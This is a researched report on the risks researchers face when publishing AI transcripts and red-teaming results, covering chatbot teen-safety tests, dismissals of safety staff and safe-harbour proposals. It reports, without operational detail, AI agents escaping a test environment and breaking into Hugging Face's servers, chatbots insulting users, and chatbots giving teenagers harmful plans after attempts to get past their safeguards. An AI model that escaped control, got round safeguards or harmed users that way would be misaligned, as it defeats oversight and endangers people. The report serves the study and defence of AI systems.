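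The researchers also repeated the prompts to collect 1,200 replies, and judged 638 of them (53%) harmful. Education Week (2025) reports that 47% of the harmful replies came with a follow-up that encouraged further harmful behaviour. According to PBS, ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

The day before the news reports appeared, OpenAI said it was still working to improve how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*. OpenAI is not known to have closed the accounts or threatened legal action, although the report openly described a breach of OpenAI's registration rule.

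OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the report. The transcripts published in the report may have contributed to the change, but so may a lawsuit that drew far more attention. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, filed it against OpenAI in late August.

#### The American visa action

The group's head, Imran Ahmed, a British permanent resident of the United States, soon faced a much more serious threat from the US government. In December 2025 the State Department named him among five Europeans it would bar from the country. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government could deport them because their presence could have serious foreign policy consequences, as Arab News' *Judge grants injunction blocking US from detaining British anti-disinformation activist* reported.

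Ahmed sued on 24 December. Shortly after midnight, Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred officials from arresting or detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). A State Department spokesperson replied that the United States had no obligation to let foreigners come or live there, the Saudi Gazette reported.

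No known source links this action to the group's tests of ChatGPT. The department accused the five of trying to "coerce" American social media platforms into censoring views they oppose, according to LexisNexis' *UK tech campaigner sues Trump administration over US sanctions*. Ahmed's group had campaigned about social media for years, and that work had already led X to sue it.

The case still matters to people who study chatbots, because many of them also study social media and are not American citizens. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, the underlying visa policy dates from May 2025 and at first covered only visa applicants. A court later found that it reached a wide range of work on social media. Rubio has said the department is "ready and willing to expand" its list of targets. A foreign researcher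 could therefore lose the right to live in the United States even if no provider objected to their work.

### Tests of teenagers' accounts (2026)

By October 2026, outsiders were testing whether the protections in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens worked. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, called the chatbot an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026).

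*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second test that month, in which researchers registered four ChatGPT accounts to imaginary 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They linked each account to a parent's account and waited at least a day before testing, presumably to give the protections time to take effect. They judged 49 of 120 initial answers (41%) harmful.

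The researchers also watched for the warnings that ChatGPT can send to parents. The British and Irish parent accounts received one within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts received none, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the tests ended. With only one account per country, the test can't show whether ChatGPT treats these countries differently or the warnings sometimes fail.

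The two studies used different accounts and models, and probably different prompts and standards for judging harm, so their results don't show that harmful answers fell from 53% to 41% between 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI is not known to have acted against either set of testers. Posing as teenagers has also become a common test method inside the industry. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, reported that contractors for Meta had used fake teen accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. A provider that tests its competitors this way would find it awkward to call the same method misconduct when a researcher uses it.

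### Four common objections

People who dispute a transcript usually say that the user provoked the model, the publisher selected the worst replies, the conversation was unrepresentative, or nobody can reproduce it. Each objection is sometimes right, but how much it matters depends on whether the publisher claims that a model *can* do something or that it *often* does.

#### The user provoked it

Roose admitted that he had tried to push Bing out of its comfort zone, so Microsoft's objection was fair in his case. It was less fair to O'Brien. The insults he described to Connecticut Public (2023) began only after he asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down because so many of its answers were inaccurate. The question was pointed, but an ordinary customer might well ask it.

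The objection is weak against Nasr and colleagues, who wanted to learn what an attacker could extract and so had to act like one. The New York Times answered similarly about Exhibit J, saying it was looking for evidence of copying that OpenAI would not disclose. In the tests with invented teenagers, researchers asked for dangerous information because real teenagers sometimes do. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate continued after some refusals, so its recorded conversations show what a persistent child could get, which is more than a child who gave up at the first refusal would have seen.

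#### The publisher selected the worst replies

Publishing the full transcript answers this objection well when the dispute is about a single conversation. Readers of Roose's transcript can see every question he asked and judge how hard he pushed, but they can't tell how many unremarkable conversations other testers had that week.

OpenAI made its most serious use of this objection against The New York Times, saying that the newspaper's examples took "tens of thousands" of attempts to produce. If it took 20,000 attempts to produce about 100 examples, the success rate was around 0.5%. That would badly weaken a claim that ChatGPT routinely gives users the newspaper's articles for free. It would do much less to weaken a claim of copying, because the model could not have reproduced such long passages without having memorised them.

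Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem by using software to compare ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from the web, which let them report how often it matched. The teenage tests also reported totals, 638 of 1,200 replies in 2025 and 49 of 120 in 2026. But people rather than software decided what was harmful, and they worked for groups with a point of view. The Center for Countering Digital Hate describes its methods as a mixture of research, public campaigns and policy advocacy. A sceptic could best respond by independently grading a sample of the replies.

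#### The conversation was unrepresentative

Microsoft's figure of about 1% suggests that conversations as long as Roose's were rare, but 1% of a popular product's conversations is still a large number. Months before Roose's conversation, a user in India named Gupta had a similar experience with a previous version of the chatbot, according to Fortune (2023). When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot replied that this was "a futile and desperate attempt". Two users in different countries are too few to show how common the behavior was, but their similar experiences make it hard to attribute it entirely to Roose's questions.

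Nasr and colleagues conceded much of this objection. In ordinary use, the version of ChatGPT they tested appeared to reveal almost no training data, and their method did not work on any other commercial model they tried. OpenAI told the court in the newspaper's case that people do not use ChatGPT to read articles in the real world. The newspaper cited press reports that some people had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls.

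The objection is strongest against the teenage tests. The 53% rate was measured on answers to a list of risky prompts, and nobody knows what share of teenagers' conversations include such prompts. If the 1,200 replies came through the API, as large batches often do, they also may not match what a teenager would see in the app. The group could answer that a harmful reply to even one child in distress is serious, however rare such conversations are. That is a good reason to fix the product, but 53% is still not an estimate of how often real teenagers come to harm.

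#### Nobody can reproduce it

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried the prompts from several published Bing conversations and could not get the same results. He suspected that Microsoft was updating the product. He then had a long conversation using different questions and met the same kind of hostility. At one point Bing deleted a reply before he could take a screenshot, so he started recording his screen. His experience suggests that a second person finding the same pattern by another route is good evidence for a transcript, even if that person cannot reproduce its exact words.

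The training-data flaw had independent confirmation before the paper came out. Nasr and colleagues note that several people posted about the same strange behaviour in early August 2023, without realising that some of the text was training data. In the newspaper's case, OpenAI called the outputs anomalous, but its promise to fix the bug implied that they were real.

No one can now repeat the 2025 test of ChatGPT exactly, because OpenAI has since changed both the models and the protections for teenagers. The 2026 tests found harmful answers again, which supports the general finding that these protections fail, but they don't show whether the 53% figure from 2025 was accurate. To judge that figure, readers depend on the screen recordings and on the Associated Press, which checked some of the exchanges.

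### Outcomes

| Dispute | What the provider said | Known action against the publisher | Change to the product | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | Welcomed the testing but blamed long, provocative sessions | None against Roose; unconfirmed loss of access for Liu | Five turns per session, soon raised to six | No legal claim |
| Training data, 2023 | Public reply not established | None | Flags on the prompts as a breach of terms | Paper published after 90 days' notice |
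| The New York Times, 2024 | Accused the newspaper of hacking | Accusation in court, but no hacking claim | Promise to fix a bug | Exhibit helped a claim survive; copyright dispute unresolved |
| Invented teenagers, 2025 | Said it was improving sensitive conversations | None | Parental controls a month later, with several likely causes | No legal claim |
| Teenagers' accounts, 2026 | Public reply not established | None | Not established | No known legal claim |

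No provider is known to have sued an independent researcher over a published transcript. This is based on press and legal coverage of prominent disputes, not on a systematic search of court records. Even such a search would miss private arbitration and lawyers' letters that persuaded someone to stay quiet. The closest known lawsuit is X's claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

The publishers in these disputes were also unusually hard to intimidate. They included a major newspaper, researchers at Google DeepMind and campaign groups experienced at getting press attention. Suspending any of them would have made the news. The student in the invented case registered truthfully, and so broke fewer rules than the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but a provider could close the student's account without anyone else noticing.

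## Risks to jobs, access and careers

Most of the people in those disputes had an employer that supported what they published. A provider's employees lack that support because the company they might embarrass is their employer. The clearest examples of people losing work over what they published or shared about a language model come from inside the providers.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA (2022)

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, tested LaMDA, a language model not yet open to the public, for discriminatory and hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document of conversations with it, and they rejected his conclusion. He also tried to find the model a lawyer and complained about Google to congressional staff.

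Google put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy. Five days later The Washington Post ran his story and he posted his conversations with LaMDA online. Google dismissed him in July, saying he had persistently violated "employment and data security policies", including the duty to safeguard product information. It also said it had reviewed his claims extensively and found them "wholly unfounded", and that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews.

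Lemoine and a colleague assembled the published transcript from several sessions, though it reads like one continuous interview. Lemoine wrote in the introduction that they had edited some of their own prompts for readability but none of LaMDA's replies. Business Insider reported that notes in the internal version gave more detail, describing an amalgam of nine conversations over two days, with some exchanges reordered and tangents cut.

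These edits matter even if every reply is quoted word for word, because a model's reply depends on the text before it. A reader of the published version can't tell how often the conversation strayed from its topic, or what led to a striking answer. Some of the questions were also leading. Early on, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

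Editing the transcript weakened Lemoine's case that the model was sentient, but Google did not give the editing as a reason for firing him. Publishing a complete and accurate transcript of an unreleased model would have broken the same policies.

### The OpenAI dismissals (2026)

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The case concerned how the three handled information and, according to two of them, how they talked to outside safety organisations. It did not concern published transcripts.

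In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to investigate, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). METR worked with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and they published their findings in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

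#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

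OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the dismissed safety team members did. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

#### The researchers' account

Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

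Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, and denied sharing any. At the time he was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

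OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. Her explanation, which does not involve evaluators, is that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, the executive's messages appeared in her inbox, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she reported it within minutes.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes another reported reason, which the letter does not discuss. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it also deletes the record that could show whether someone had shared a secret. This would worry an employer and leave the employee unable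 to prove their innocence.

#### Where the accounts conflict

The two sides may partly be describing the same events. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI considered off limits, OpenAI could call this mishandling information, while he could see it as doing his job. The main question is whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI says they were. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and the company was still developing its policies as the work went on. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages.

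On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's systems for monitoring agents. In November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors.

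OpenAI had already fired two people for alleged leaking in 2024, Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said that the "leak" was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. This is Aschenbrenner's own account, but it is similar enough to Balesni's to suggest that sharing drafts with outsiders is risky at OpenAI, even after removing sensitive details.

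### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits the developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report certain dangers. Each part of the test narrows it:

| Question | What SB 53 protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Other employees, contractors, external evaluators and customers |
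| What are they reporting? | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | Most bias, bad advice and privacy problems |
| Whom do they tell? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate | Journalists, outside researchers and the public |

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that teaches teenagers to starve themselves could harm more than 50 people over a year without meeting this definition.

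Covered employees have fairly strong protection. They can sue, and if they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

The three OpenAI researchers probably held jobs that the law covers. But METR is not on the law's list of recipients, so what Korbak told METR would not be a protected report. A concern he raised with his managers might be protected if it was serious enough. An older California law covers employees in every job who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a manager, but it doesn't cover publication either.

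In a 2024 letter quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements made it harder to hold AI companies to account. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, and that no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. SB 53 partly closes this gap, because a report of catastrophic danger does not have to allege a crime.

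The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and self-employed workers. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or there is an imminent danger.

None of these laws helps the student in the invented case, who is a customer and reports to nobody at the provider.

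### What external evaluators gain and give up

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that external evaluators usually get access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment that uses non-public information.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed some of their terms for outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

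| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | A separately agreed scope for each assessor |
| Veto over reports | None | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | No such power known | OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic's terms look better for the evaluator, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. News coverage focused on the absence of a veto. In France, Boero (2026) began *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* with the point that Anthropic could not silence METR.

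Redaction can still remove much of the evidence behind a published finding. On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of the basis for the estimate.

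A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the review. This power is very broad when a reviewer works mainly from internal data. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them.

The same review gives some reason to think that METR can publish unwelcome findings. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator worried about losing access could easily have left out the second point.

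SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at will, and the two organisations are too close. The essay quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR is less exposed financially. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of the models, and it raised commitments of around $71 million from funders in the six months to August 2026. But this funding doesn't remove the risk of revocation, because METR can't do this work anywhere else if Anthropic withdraws its access.

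An evaluator's findings can also depend on the scope of the data it receives. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood data for only a limited period of the Hugging Face incident, and whether it had refused them anything. The questions show how an honest report on a short period can leave readers unsure what happened before and after it, though they don't prove that OpenAI hid evidence.

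People also move between evaluators and providers. Balesni helped found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. These moves give evaluators useful knowledge, but someone who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to judge it leniently now. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships.

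### Depending on a provider for access

Independent researchers don't need a provider's approval to publish, but many depend on one company's product, and that company can disrupt their work without meaning any harm. In March 2023 OpenAI gave customers three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and nobody could have repeated those experiments without it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available through its programme for researchers.

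That programme offers free or subsidised API use, and Anthropic has run a similar one. Credits can make a large study possible for a researcher without funding. But the company chooses who receives them, and a researcher who will need more next year may hesitate to publish findings critical of the company. There is no public evidence that either company has refused credits because of an applicant's findings, though a rejected applicant would have trouble finding out if that was the reason.

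Losing one account can damage several projects. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been collecting political advertisements with the help of volunteers. Facebook said their browser tool broke its rules and endangered users' privacy. The researchers also lost access to other Facebook data they were using to study misinformation about vaccines. A laboratory that uses one provider's API for all its work could have all of it disrupted if one red-teaming study led to a suspension.

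Researchers can try to avoid this by asking for permission first, but companies may not reply. In a November 2026 red-teaming study, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their models, got no reply and left those models untested.

Their main experiment used five open-weight models instead. They rewrote real red-teaming instructions into 45 versions, had a model generate 100 attacks from each, and ran every attack on all five targets, for a total of 22,500. The wording of the instructions significantly predicted how often attacks succeeded. They found similar patterns when they used a frontier model as both attacker and target, but the experiment can't show how the models they left out would have behaved.

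Four of the nine authors worked at Google and the others were at Cornell Tech or Carnegie Mellon, so a lack of credentials probably doesn't explain why the requests went unanswered. Perhaps nobody responsible saw them, since companies receive many emails. But where a provider's terms forbid bypassing safeguards without prior authorisation, as Anthropic's do, an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal. The company doesn't have to give a reason, and the researcher has no decision to appeal.

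### Universities, journals and employers

University ethics boards mainly protect people. American federal rules define a human subject as a living individual, so a board will often decide that it doesn't need to review scripted conversations with a chatbot. The student then avoids weeks of paperwork but has no approval to show a journal or a suspicious provider. The board would probably have to consider the study if real teenagers took part, and perhaps if the student recruited volunteers to grade disturbing replies and studied their judgments.

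The university's lawyers represent the university, which may be a customer of the provider, so they may advise against a study that breaches the provider's terms even if a lawsuit is very unlikely. A professor might persuade them to accept the risk, but a doctoral student with two years of funding left may find it easier to change the topic.

Journals publish behavioural research on language models, but a close reading of one long conversation is harder to publish than a controlled experiment with many prompts, which reviewers know how to assess. *Nature* published such an experiment in 2024, in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models matched texts in African American English and standard American English. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. With a close reading, the provider may also have replaced the model by the time a journal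 has reviewed the paper.

Much transcript research appears first as a preprint, a blog post or a campaign group's report. These can reach the public and the provider quickly, but academic hiring committees usually give more weight to peer-reviewed papers. AI companies and evaluators may care less about the format if the work is good. No known survey compares how employers treat this kind of research, so advice to students about it rests mostly on anecdote.

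### Evidence of a chilling effect

In 2024, the Register of Copyrights refused an exemption for AI research and gave weight to the lack of a concrete example of research that the law had stopped. Feffer and colleagues come close to providing such an example for access and permission, because they named a test they wanted to run but did not run it on some models. They may have feared punishment or simply wanted to follow the rules, but either way nobody learned how those models would have performed.

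The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their dismissal had made people they used to work with afraid to speak. They knew these people well, but they were also defending their own reputations, and nobody has published a survey of the people who stayed. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It may have been cautious about its access, or just reluctant to discuss another organisation's staff.

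Older fields offer better evidence. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed security researchers for a 2016 report, and 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure may be too high for the whole field. In 2021 the German group AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram after a meeting with Facebook. The group said Facebook had threatened "more formal engagement" at the meeting if the dispute continued. Facebook denied threatening to sue. No lawsuit followed, so a count of court cases would not include the episode.

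A low number of lawsuits can't show that deterrence is weak, because deterrence reduces the number. Suppose 100 researchers each plan a study with a 2% chance of provoking a lawsuit. If all of them go ahead, the expected number of lawsuits is two. If 95 abandon their studies, it falls to 0.1, and a year without lawsuits is likely even though almost all the planned research has been lost.

The researchers who go ahead are also likely to be the hardest to intimidate, like the publishers in the disputes over transcripts. A company seldom needs to sue anyone else, since it can close an account for almost nothing. (By the same logic, few suspensions would not show that researchers feel safe.)

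Researchers publish a great deal of critical work on commercial models, some of it openly in breach of the terms. The absence of lawsuits is therefore not evidence of widespread fear, and deterrence has not shut the field down. It probably has more influence on which models people test and how they test them. The student might run the 2,000 conversations on a downloaded model and finish the thesis on time, without testing the chatbot that teenagers use.

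## Safe-harbour proposals and the protections in force

A provider could remove much of this fear by promising not to punish good-faith research. Many software companies make such promises, called safe harbours, to people who look for security flaws. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend the researcher's account or otherwise cut off access. People who study how language models behave have been asking for both since 2024 but have received little of either.

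### The 2024 review of seven developers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and made the best-known proposal for changing them. The 23 authors included Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned. They checked whether each company offered a safe harbour, explained how it enforced its rules, gave users some reason when it blocked a prompt, and allowed appeals:

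| Developer | Safe harbour in early 2024 | Explained its enforcement | Gave some reason for blocking | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some model-safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
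| Cohere | None as such, but allowed stress tests if users reported bad outputs immediately | No | No | No |

OpenAI came closest to full protection. It had widened its promise only in January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, and the authors still found the scope ambiguous. Parts of the table are now out of date. Anthropic, for example, has since added an appeals procedure. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated the conclusion that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection, but it summarises the same review, so it isn't independent confirmation.

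The paper also reports that, to the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The authors withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or what led to them. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

Their account of the wider harm came from informal conversations with colleagues. They reported that some researchers chose milder subjects because they were unsure how a company would react, for example testing text when images would have been more revealing. The authors admitted that their sample left out anyone who had been deterred from doing the research at all. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy exempted research, but got no answer.

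### What the two promises would contain

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for a legal safe harbour that a company could adopt. The company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

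Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company, would offer a transparent appeal, and would reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised. "Reasonable efforts" is weaker than an unconditional promise, presumably because automated filters will sometimes suspend researchers by mistake.

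Unlike most existing safe harbours, both promises would cover attempts to produce anything the company's usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting the service or exposing other people's data, and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

An open letter published with the paper turned the proposal into two requests to companies, which DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes. It asked them to "indemnify" good-faith research and to have independent reviewers assess researchers' applications, so that companies no longer choose their own evaluators. Indemnifying someone normally means covering their losses, but the paper's draft wording would not oblige a company to pay a researcher's legal bills. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), a memo to Congress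 by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed the letter.

#### Why one promise is not enough

Suppose the student in the invented case has only the legal promise. After 1,700 conversations, an automated system flags the account and the provider closes it. The provider has kept its promise not to sue, but the study is over. Returning under another name would increase the student's legal risk, because the promise covers only people who follow the rules, and *Power Ventures* suggests that returning after a ban could violate the CFAA.

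A technical promise alone leaves the student exposed to legal action. The student could finish all 2,000 conversations without interruption, and the provider could then bring a claim for breach of contract on the day of publication, when the student no longer needs the account.

The technical promise is probably worth more to most researchers, because providers are not known to have sued independent researchers over transcripts but can suspend an account in seconds. Companies have also been less willing to make the technical promise.

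### Who would decide what counts as good faith

When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A researcher who has just embarrassed a company can't rely on a promise that only the company can interpret. Longpre and colleagues therefore said the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that the company should not have this power.

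They suggested letting trusted third parties, such as universities and nonprofits, make some decisions about accounts. Each organisation would receive its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. It would decide which of its researchers could use them and would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The authors proposed that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American government programme that shares computing resources with academics, help choose the first partners. They recognised that companies might accept only a few partners or leave out the more critical ones.

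Companies unwilling to share control could offer a better appeals process instead. In the paper's sketch, researchers would register their names, institution, timetable and sensitive topics before starting. If the provider's systems later flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution and had followed the disclosure rules, and whether the violations matched the registered plan. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

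This arrangement would suit a university laboratory well but would do much less for a researcher with no institution, who would fail the first check. It could also cause trouble for a doctoral student, because a company that still had doubts could suspend the account and contact the student's supervisor. A system built on API keys would give researchers safer access to the API, which Wang and colleagues showed does not reliably behave like the chat product.

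### Objections to safe harbours

Providers might reasonably worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person had done, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who wrote malware with a model and sold it would not have followed the disclosure rules, so the promise would not cover them.

That reply works for lawsuits, which come after the conduct, but it is less convincing for account suspensions. A provider that leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates may give a criminal two more weeks of answers, and it cannot take those answers back if it later finds bad faith.

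Klyman and colleagues go further and overstate the case, asserting that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. A company can usually fix a published flaw in ordinary software. But OpenAI has explained that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", so a published method of attack might keep working for months. The original paper is more careful and accepts that the trade-off needs more empirical study. Much behavioural research doesn't raise this problem. For example, a criminal couldn't misuse a count of how often a chatbot refers distressed teenagers to a helpline.

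A second difficulty is that a provider can't tell a user's intent from the logs. The student's 2,000 conversations could look like distillation, or like questions from someone who really wants to know how to starve. Registration would not prove good faith, since a person could register a study and misuse the answers. But the provider would know who that person was and which institution had vouched for them, details that most criminals would rather not give.

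A company can't make promises for anyone else. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed legal safe harbour would cover civil claims but not criminal charges, and that generating some kinds of content, particularly images, can be a crime whatever the reason. GitHub promises not to sue or report good-faith security researchers, but warns them that it can't bind third parties.

The promise might still help against prosecution, because in a CFAA case a written statement from the computer's owner that the access was authorised would be strong evidence for the defence. It would not prevent a lawsuit by a person whom the model falsely accused of fraud in a published transcript, or by a newspaper whose article the model reproduced.

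Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower safe harbour for both safety research and formal audits. It would protect only auditors who followed established best practice, and would avoid creating "a liability gap", presumably one in which nobody is liable to a person harmed by careless testing. Requiring best practice is sensible for professional auditors, but behavioural research has few practices settled enough to serve as a legal test.

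### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the closest thing to a ready-made promise of protection for this kind of research. HackerOne's customers, which often pay bug bounties for reports of flaws, can adopt it alongside the 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers security research.

A company that adopts HackerOne's new framework agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. According to HackerOne's guide for customers, this covers probing a model's behaviour, its unintended outputs and ways past its safety measures. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's charging policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The framework is partly an attempt to fill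 that gap.

The company also promises not to take legal action and grants a limited exemption from any terms that would restrict the research. If a third party makes a claim over authorised research, the company must support the researcher. That support could range from a letter confirming the authorisation to paying for a lawyer, and the difference would matter greatly to a student.

The promise applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. Someone who reaches a model through a service such as OpenRouter uses at least two companies' systems, and one company's promise would not bind the other.

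HackerOne's guide adds principles for interpreting safe harbours. Protection should apply by default, without the researcher having to accept special terms first. A company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and if it and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practice. A company may not withdraw protection retroactively. These principles meet the main condition that Longpre and colleagues set for a legal safe harbour.

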